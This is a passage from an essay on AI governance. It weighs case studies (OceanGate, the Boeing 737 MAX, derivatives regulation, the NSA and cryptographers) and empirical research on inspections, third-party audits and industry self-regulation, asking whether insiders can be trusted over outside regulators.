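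Rush was partly right about the regulators. The Coast Guard admitted that its guidance on submersibles dated from 1993, that it had no designated submersible expert at headquarters, and that its inspectors often could not assess these vessels. Canadian officials treated Titan as cargo on its support ship, and few knew their department had a 2005 policy on passenger submersibles. Yet local Coast Guard officers had blocked OceanGate's requests to carry paying passengers on an earlier submersible, and they didn't need to understand carbon fibre to do so. Rush also rejected advice from people who understood the engineering.

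His complaint about slow approvals also deserves an answer. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), inquiry chairman Jason Neubauer called for both stronger oversight and "clear options" for operators whose ideas fall outside existing rules. A faster route to approval would have helped an honest innovator, but OceanGate would still have had to show an outsider its test results.

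### Boeing's 737 MAX

Unlike OceanGate, which avoided its regulators, Boeing did much of its regulator's work. The 737 MAX was the twelfth version of an airliner that first flew in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in March 2017. The plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

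In October 2018, a faulty reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight until it crashed into the sea off Indonesia. The same malfunction brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so for decades it appointed engineers at the manufacturers to do some of the checking. Under a rule it adopted in 2005, manufacturers could choose and manage these people themselves. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, supervised by a few dozen FAA staff. They were supposed to represent the regulator, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

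Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and delegating routine parts to them gives a regulator more time for the dangerous ones, as long as it knows which parts are dangerous. Boeing first presented MCAS as a function that would work only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but the FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not learn of the change. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked them to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed.

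Boeing also did not disclose a worrying test result. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. House investigators found that the company had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots "in several critical instances", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX.

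Messages that Boeing gave to Congress show what some employees thought of regulators. One employee said a presentation to the FAA was like "dogs watching TV", though he included himself among those who could not follow it. The chief technical pilot wrote of "jedi-mind tricking regulators" abroad into accepting his training plan. In November 2016, after seeing MCAS behave wildly in a simulator, he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change to MCAS either.

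The mockery had some basis, because the FAA did not understand the system it had approved. But that was partly because Boeing had withheld facts and partly because other people were doing the agency's work. Engineers learn how flight-control systems fail by checking them, so an agency that hands over the checking gradually loses that skill. Manufacturers can then cite the agency's slowness as a reason to delegate more. In early October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress passed a law that pushed the FAA to do so. An AI agency that relied entirely on the companies' testers could lose its competence in the same way.

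The FAA also made poor decisions. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, it grounded them later than most other countries did. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency from its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

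Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. But that December Congress, with support from both parties, gave the FAA power to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS. The agency had already shown it could recover some of its skill. In June 2019 its pilots tested Boeing's proposed fix in a simulator and found another fault that could push the plane's nose down. The FAA kept the MAX on the ground until November 2020, which was expensive for Boeing, but by then the FAA's own staff had examined the system.

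### The derivatives dispute of 1998

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Companies use derivatives to protect themselves against price changes, and speculators use them to bet on those changes. Some derivatives trade on public exchanges, and banks and their clients arrange the rest privately, in what is known as the over-the-counter market. In the 1990s, no American regulator had a full picture of who owed what to whom in that market.

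Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the small agency that oversaw the futures exchanges. In May 1998 the agency published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a "concept release" in which it asked whether this private market needed different rules. The release imposed no new rules, and POGO, a group that monitors the US government, calls it "a sort of regulatory trial balloon" in *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*.

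More powerful officials had tried to talk Born out of it at a meeting in April. On the day the release came out, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued a *Joint Statement* (1998) expressing "grave concerns" and questioning whether the CFTC had authority over the market. Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, repeated the objection to the Senate in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony*. Michael Greenberger, who worked for Born and was on her side of the dispute, later said that Summers had also called to tell her that bankers in his office were predicting a financial crisis if she went ahead.

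The officials had a serious legal argument. American law generally made a futures contract unenforceable if the parties had not traded it on an approved exchange. If the CFTC suggested that private swaps, in which two parties exchange streams of payments, might count as futures, the losers on existing contracts could refuse to pay. The SEC told Congress that ordinary swaps were not futures and that the industry overwhelmingly agreed. But this was an argument for protecting existing contracts, which Congress could have done with a short law while the CFTC kept collecting answers. The Treasury instead proposed a bill to stop the agency from acting. In July, Born urged senators to consider the bill very carefully (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998).

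Two months later Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with derivatives covering more than a trillion dollars' worth of assets, came close to collapse. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared what a sudden failure would do to markets and persuaded the fund's main creditors to rescue it. Even so, in October Congress barred the CFTC from making new rules on these derivatives for about six months. At a later Senate hearing, the committee's chairman said he had asked for a study of the market after the fund's near collapse, partly because the CFTC might try to regulate the market "unilaterally". By then Born had left. Her successor joined the Treasury, the Fed and the SEC in recommending that Congress exempt most private derivatives, and the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 did so.

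The market grew from contracts on about $95 trillion of underlying assets in 2000 to about $673 trillion in mid-2008. Those totals greatly overstate the money at risk because many contracts offset one another. Even so, regulators could not see where the risks were. The insurer AIG had sold huge numbers of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, without holding enough cash to cover them. When AIG ran short of cash in September 2008, the government rescued it, eventually committing about $182 billion.

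That October, Greenspan told a House committee that he had trusted banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders and was in a state of "shocked disbelief". Asked whether he had been wrong about derivatives, he answered, "Partially." He accepted that credit default swaps had serious problems, but said they had hardly featured when officials debated the issue in the 1990s and that most other derivatives were working well. His distinction is fair. Born's inquiry would not have stopped reckless mortgage lending, and nobody can say what rules it would have produced. But it would probably have given officials better information about the market, which is a minimal demand for an outside institution to make.

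The people who resisted oversight in this case were government officials. They had excellent credentials and no direct stake in the banks' profits, so they resemble Dahl's guardians more than OceanGate's managers. People who doubt governments can reasonably cite this case, because three powerful bodies made the same mistake and together silenced a fourth. But their mistake was to trust the banks to police themselves, and under the insider argument governments would trust AI companies in the same way. In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC and the SEC authority over most of the market.

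### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American communications. Until the 1970s it and its allies had most of the world's expertise in cryptography, the study of secret codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. Banks and businesses could use the idea, and so could foreign governments whose messages the NSA wanted to read.

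The following year, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers planned a symposium that included papers by Hellman's group. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, says they contained examples of powerful new encryption schemes. An NSA employee, writing unofficially, warned the institute that presenting such work might break export laws, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). A Stanford lawyer concluded that the rules on classified information did not apply, but was less certain about the law on exporting arms. Hellman gave the talks himself to spare his students the legal risk, and nobody prosecuted him.

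The government tried other ways to limit open research. In 1978 officials ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret after he applied for a patent, then withdrew the order within months when he protested. *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, by Landau, recounts that the NSA also tried to take over funding for some proposals that mathematicians had sent to the National Science Foundation. The agency asked Congress for a law to limit publication but did not get one, according to The Encryption Compendium.

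In 1981 the NSA settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it their papers before publication and it could request changes but not require them. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reports that a National Science Foundation advisory committee called even this a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's work. That seems too strong for a system that anyone could ignore, though researchers who depended on federal grants may have felt less free to ignore it. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences review concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and ultimately weaken American security.

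#### What the outsiders got right and wrong

The NSA was competent, and its dispute with Diffie and Hellman over the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the government adopted in 1977, shows how much it knew. The cipher used a key of 56 binary digits, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Diffie and Hellman argued that a wealthy attacker could build a machine to try them all. Officials disputed this, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built such a machine for less than $250,000, and it found a key in under three days.

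Some academics also wrongly suspected that tables inside the cipher hid a weakness. IBM had designed the tables, with the NSA's knowledge, to resist a method of attack that academics did not publish until about 1990. The government experts knew more than their critics, but the critics were right about the length of the key. The NSA had a conflict of interest, because codes that protected Americans could also protect the people it spied on.

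#### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the government proposed a chip called Clipper as a compromise between privacy and wiretapping. It would encrypt telephone calls but still let the police decrypt them. Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the chip sent an encrypted copy of each conversation's key along with the conversation. Agents with a warrant could decrypt that copy using keys the government held. The cipher was secret, so outsiders had to take much of its security on trust.

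Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a prototype card that used the same system and described a flaw in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The locked key was sent in a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. A receiving chip would decrypt a message only if this field passed a check, but the check value had just 16 binary digits, or 65,536 possibilities. A user could therefore try random fields on his own chip until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average, or less than an hour. The receiving chip would accept the forged field and decrypt the message as usual, but agents who unlocked the field would find a useless key.

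AT&T, which sold telephones containing Clipper, pointed out that the attack was harder during a live call because few people would wait as long as it took to connect. It was more practical for email and stored files. The attack defeated the government's access, the one feature that distinguished Clipper from other encryption, but the flaw did not make the encryption easier for criminals to break. The NSA deserves some credit for letting an outsider test its work, although it would have learned of the problem earlier if it had published the design first.

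Clipper lasted only until 1996, according to *Remember the Clipper chip?*. Blaze's paper was one of several reasons it ended. Civil-liberties groups opposed the chip, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that the US government could tap. Strong encryption later became routine protection for online banking and shopping. It also made some criminal investigations harder, so the problem the police wanted Clipper to solve was real.

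This is the clearest of the four cases in which people were right to resist an outside institution. The cryptographers resisted by publishing their work, so the NSA and everyone else could check the mathematics and use it. They did not need anyone to trust their character, and did not ask for the power to decide who could have encryption. An AI company that refuses to let the government see its tests claims similar independence without offering similar proof.

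Publishing is not always a safe way to resist regulators, however. Nobody can take back a published method, so the cryptographers were also imposing their judgement on everyone else. They could defend that because encryption mainly protects people. The same defence would be much weaker for a paper explaining how to make a virus more contagious, or for the weights of a model that could help someone do it. In those cases a company could instead show its evidence to independent experts in private.

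### The eight cases compared

The table compares these disputes with the four research cases. Outsiders lacked knowledge in several of them, including some that ended in disaster, so a regulator's ignorance does not show that insiders will do better on their own. Whether other people could check the evidence is a somewhat better guide to how a case turned out. The medical experiments are an exception, because publishing the results did not stop them.

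| Case | Were the outsiders incompetent? | Did insiders gain from independence? | Could others check the evidence? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Partly, but their questions exposed real errors | Yes, it could promote reactors more freely | Not until hearings and legal threats forced it | Congress abolished the agency in 1974 |
| Reactor owners inspecting one another | Partly, since the owners' inspectors had more operating experience | Yes, they kept their reports private | The regulator could, but the public could not | Safety improved, with a public regulator in reserve |
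| Gene-splicing biologists | No, Cambridge residents judged well | Yes, they could pursue their research | Yes | Federal and city rules, and no known disaster |
| Doctors experimenting on patients | No, not on the ethical question | Yes, in data and careers | Other doctors could, but patients could not | Scandal, then compulsory review of publicly funded studies |
| OceanGate | The coast guards partly, the industry's specialists no | Yes, it avoided costs and delays | No | Five deaths |
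| Boeing 737 MAX | Partly, and delegation made it worse | Yes, in speed and lower training costs | No, Boeing withheld crucial facts | 346 deaths and tighter limits on delegation |
| Derivatives | Unknown, because the CFTC never finished its inquiry | The banks did, but the officials had no direct stake | Very little, because the contracts were private | Exemption in 2000, crisis in 2008, regulation in 2010 |
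| Cryptographers | No, but the NSA had a conflict of interest | Yes, in reputation and sometimes in business | Yes, they published it | Open research survived and Clipper failed |

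## Measured effects of inspection, audit and self-regulation

Nobody knows what would have happened to OceanGate or Boeing under a better regulator, or under none. To find out whether inspections usually improve safety, researchers need to compare many similar workplaces, only some of which were inspected. Simply comparing the two groups is misleading because inspectors tend to go where there has been an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they visit look dangerous even if the visits help. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even statistical adjustments for these differences can give highly inaccurate results. Choosing which workplaces to inspect by lottery removes most of the problem.

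### Inspections chosen by lottery

California's workplace safety agency randomly picks some workplaces in high-injury industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not picked. Inspected employers had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or drove firms out of business. Their estimates are rough, and the true fall in injuries could have been as small as 2%.

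The U.S. Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, points out a weakness in the design. The researchers knew which firms the lottery had picked but did not have the list it drew from, so they built the comparison group themselves. That group may have included firms that the lottery picked but the inspectors skipped. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the department rated the evidence "moderate".

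The same three researchers later studied 13,251 workplaces with unusually high injury rates that had entered a federal inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. The lottery was run by OSHA, the federal safety agency that received the OceanGate complaint. This time the researchers had a true comparison group, and they registered their analysis in advance so they could not pick the most flattering result afterwards. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, being selected for inspection cut serious injuries by only 3% over four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, which is just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

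OSHA inspected about 80% of the workplaces it had picked. After adjusting for this, each inspection prevented about 0.8 serious injuries and cost the agency $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented. The true effect may be larger, because within three years OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces it had not picked. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The preregistered analysis deserves more weight, but under either estimate the benefit is modest and the cost is low.

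Inspections can still hurt a firm that has to make expensive repairs. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. At plants fined less than $100 per worker, employment rose by about 5% relative to the unfined plants, and the chance of closure fell by half. At plants fined more, employment fell by about 1% and the chance of closure rose by 70%.

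Watson's explanation is that small fines tend to be for lacking cheap precautions that managers had overlooked. Protecting workers from lead mostly means laundering their clothes, and the average fine for a lead violation is $12 per worker. Protecting them from methylene chloride, a solvent, requires costly air filters and monitoring, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. OSHA does not impose fines at random, so the fined plants may have differed in ways the matching did not account for. If Watson is right, though, managers sometimes misjudge the risks in their own plants, against their own interests, and a visiting official who knows the plant far less well can correct them.

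### Whether officials know where to look

Choosing workplaces at random is a good way to measure the effect of inspections, but probably a poor way to decide where to inspect. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) points out that OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, so a great deal depends on which ones they pick. OSHA favours workplaces with bad injury records, but some of these have already improved, and others will not change however often they are inspected. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many with the same budget.

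*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator doubled the rate of inspection at some plants, and a lottery decided where the extra visits went. The plants' compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves. When officials chose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones they thought dirtiest up to ten times.

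The researchers estimated that an inspection chosen by officials cut three times as much pollution as a random one. That figure comes from simulations with an economic model, so it is less certain than the experimental results. They also concluded that the officials' information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

The complaint that officials are ignorant was partly true in Gujarat. They knew much less than they needed to, but enough to choose whom to inspect much better than random selection would. Officials with that choice can also harass an enemy or spare a friend. Random inspections would prevent both, but in Gujarat they would have lost about two-thirds of the benefit. People who fear malice more than incompetence may find that loss acceptable.

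### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

The researchers also ran an experiment on private auditors in the same state over the same period. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit a plant for no more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The usual price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

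In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, a lottery assigned each plant an auditor, who was paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the colleges'.

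Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke. When the engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of their readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit.

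The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them. The old system had therefore corrupted auditors who could do the job properly, and recruiting more honest auditors might have achieved little.

Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is larger than the legal limit itself (30 milligrams per litre). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of plants complying with the law hardly changed. The estimated effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants that had stayed under the old system, and it shrank by a third to a half when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

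Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they could not say how much each part contributed. Assigning auditors by lottery without raising their fee might have left them unable to afford any measurements. The regulator also mattered. Plants had good reason to fear an honest report because it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries, but an AI company that chooses and pays its own evaluators has the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

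### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without such a regulator backing the effort. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbours.

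Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The pollution code required them to keep reducing waste but set no minimum amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of similar-sized facilities in the same line of business. Members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation scheme, were dirtier than other firms before it started. Afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members, although this difference was not significant in a stricter analysis that allowed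 for lasting differences between firms. A cautious conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over those years, and a company could have cited that fall in defence of Responsible Care. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme may have had little to do with it. However, members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made members look dirtier than they were.

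Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a longer record, covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To account for differences between firms that join a self-regulation programme and those that don't, they used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect how much it pollutes. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

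The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimates that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds, counting accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Both estimates depend on the assumption that their instruments affect the outcome only through membership, which nobody can fully test.

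If both results are right, the most likely explanation is that companies guard more carefully against harm to themselves than against harm to others. An explosion kills a company's own workers, wrecks its plant and gets into the newspapers, whereas a slightly higher level of toxic waste mostly harms people downwind who may never find out. The owners of nuclear reactors who inspected one another were also protecting themselves. By this reasoning, an AI company should be trusted more to stop thieves from stealing its models than to prevent its customers from harming strangers, since the theft would cost the company more money.

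By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the programme's codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that in 2005 the industry required all members to obtain independent certification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. An industry can therefore learn from outside criticism, but King and Lenox could criticise the programme only because federal law had forced every sizeable plant to publish its emissions.

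In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for their own violations and report them. These facilities were more likely to keep that promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

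The finding about threats suggests that tougher regulators are not enough. Companies that volunteer without being threatened may have managers who care about the rules, rather than managers who just want a threat to go away. But even these companies did better under close surveillance. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to conventional enforcement but cannot replace it. They did not assign surveillance at random, so some of its apparent effect may come from other differences between the facilities.

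### The coronavirus test of February 2020

The best recent evidence for the insider argument is a faulty coronavirus test from a US public health agency. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed the test in January 2020, soon after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on February 4, and the CDC sent kits to public health laboratories across the country. Within days, most of the laboratories reported that the kits detected the virus in samples that contained none.

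The CDC's investigators later found that one component of its test had become contaminated and another was badly designed. The CDC had some of the world's best virologists and long experience of making tests, so these were ordinary mistakes by competent people. They did so much damage because hardly anyone else was allowed to test.

Hospital and university laboratories often make their own tests, which the FDA normally lets them use without its approval. When the government declared an emergency on February 4, these laboratories needed FDA authorisation to use a coronavirus test. A virologist at the University of Washington emailed his application, then learned he also had to post a paper copy and a disc containing the files. On February 29, the FDA began letting qualified laboratories start testing before it had reviewed their applications. By then, the virus was spreading undetected around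 Seattle.

A rule meant to protect patients kept competent laboratories idle for 25 days while the danger grew daily. A two-approval rule did harm here because waiting was more dangerous than acting. The government had also made itself the main supplier of tests while judging everyone else's, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated reactors.

The FDA had reason to be cautious, though. Its officials later reported that 82 of the first 125 applications they examined from laboratories had problems with how the laboratory had designed or checked the test. They were defending their own agency, but its experience with antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, supports them. In March the FDA let companies sell these tests without authorisation. Many unreliable tests reached the market, and the agency reversed the policy in May.

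South Korea's government avoided the same delay. Its officials met test makers in late January and urged them to start work, authorised the first commercial test on February 4, and had tested tens of thousands of people by the end of the month. South Korea had changed its law after a deadly outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015 to allow quick approval of tests in an emergency. The American delay is strong evidence against a slow approval rule with a single supplier, but much weaker evidence against government approval in general.

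### The cost of slow drug approval

Economists have argued about the FDA's caution for half a century. From 1938, a company had to satisfy the agency that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide because she found the safety evidence inadequate. She depended on the manufacturer's data, and the manufacturer repeatedly pressed her to approve the drug. Elsewhere, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

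The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. From the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size, he calculated that the number would have stayed near 40 without the law. To put a cost on this loss, he estimated how much patients valued the missing drugs.

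He weighed this against the money that the law saved patients from wasting on useless drugs. If many of the new drugs sold before 1962 had been useless, he reasoned, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them, but sales of those drugs showed little sign of a drop. He concluded that the law had harmed patients overall as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their prescriptions would have.

Later work weakened both halves of this calculation. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had no equally strict law. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something besides the 1962 law was evidently slowing discovery in both countries, though the larger American fall suggests that regulation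 contributed.

Peltzman's trust in doctors' experience was less well founded. After 1962 the FDA had experts review about 3,400 products already on sale, and it eventually judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had kept prescribing these for years. When patients get better after taking an ineffective drug, they and their doctors often credit the drug. Counting drugs also treats a breakthrough and a minor variation as equal, so if the law mostly blocked minor variations, it harmed patients less than the count implies.

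Slow drug approval did harm patients, and Congress found a way to reduce the harm. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Review times roughly halved. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000. As in the Gujarat experiment, the industry funded the checks, but no company could choose who checked it.

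In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. Hurried reviewers may miss things. A regulator with enough staff can work faster without becoming much more careless, but a deadline alone probably cannot achieve this.

### From known hazards to new ones

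Most of the good evidence concerns familiar dangers. OSHA has nearly 1,000 written standards, so its inspectors know roughly what a safe workplace looks like. In Gujarat, two teams could measure the same chimney a few days apart and expect similar results, and the law set a limit on emissions. No comparable limit exists for how much an AI model may help someone build a weapon, and an official who finds that a model can help may not know whether that ability is dangerous.

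Researchers will also struggle to measure whether AI regulation works. Even with data from more than 13,000 workplaces, evidence of a 3% fall in injuries fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. There are only a few frontier AI companies, and the disasters their staff most fear have not happened. Anyone who insists on this kind of evidence before accepting a regulator will never get it, and insiders cannot provide it for their own judgement either.

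The findings on incentives depend less on the technology. An auditor who needs the client's next contract has a reason to please the client, whether the audit covers pollution or AI. A second team can also repeat tests on an AI model, as the engineering colleges did with pollution tests in Gujarat. There are so few AI companies that an inspectorate could visit all of them instead of guessing which to visit, but it would still have to guess which dangers to look for.

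Drug approval is a closer parallel to AI than factory inspection, because Kelsey and her colleagues had to use evidence supplied by the makers to judge products that nobody fully understood. They could at least demand controlled trials. The closest parallel to AI's speed of change is February 2020, when a rule that had made sense for years became harmful within weeks. An AI regulator should expect the same of some of its own rules, and South Korea's experience suggests that the law should let it change them in days.

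## How the belief can come to excuse unaccountable control

Some of the auditors in Gujarat who passed dirty chimneys probably never measured them, so they can hardly have believed their own figures. But people can also reach a convenient conclusion honestly, by weighing evidence so that it favours the conclusion they want, which psychologists call *motivated reasoning*. Insiders who would rather not have a regulator could sincerely come to believe that no regulator is fit for the job.

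### Negotiators who read the same file differently

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit. One person played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and the other played the driver. They had half an hour to agree on a payment, and delay cost them both money. If they failed, the payment was set at $30,560, the amount a judge had awarded after reading the same file. Before negotiating, each of them wrote down what a neutral person would think fair and guessed the judge's figure, with a small bonus for coming close.

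Half of the pairs learned which side they were on before reading the file, and the rest learned afterwards. Of the pairs who knew their sides first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Everyone had the same facts and incentives, so the likely cause is how they read the file. As Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the researchers expected this because it seems easier to take in information in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate.

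The size of the effect is doubtful. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and found a much smaller drop in settlements. One of their statistical tests favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still called the replication a success, because the effect was in the same direction as in the original and self-serving weighing of the arguments accounted for all of it.

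A larger study found a strong bias in people who had no money at stake. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued one side of a mock Supreme Court case or heard it as judges. When asked afterwards who would win, more than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would, compared with fewer than one in five of those who had argued against it. In most classes, the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less.

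Spamann doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name for this bias, since it outlasts the role and any motive that came with it. People may simply find rehearsed arguments easier to remember. An AI executive who has spent years arguing that Congress cannot handle the technology could therefore be biased even if she had sold all her shares.

### Auditors who wanted to be accurate

Professionals, like students, can be biased toward the side they work for. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms five cases in which the rules had no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that the company being audited had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second.

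The gap is modest, and the auditors' own valuations of the disputed items did not differ significantly. But the auditors only had to imagine a client, and they had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

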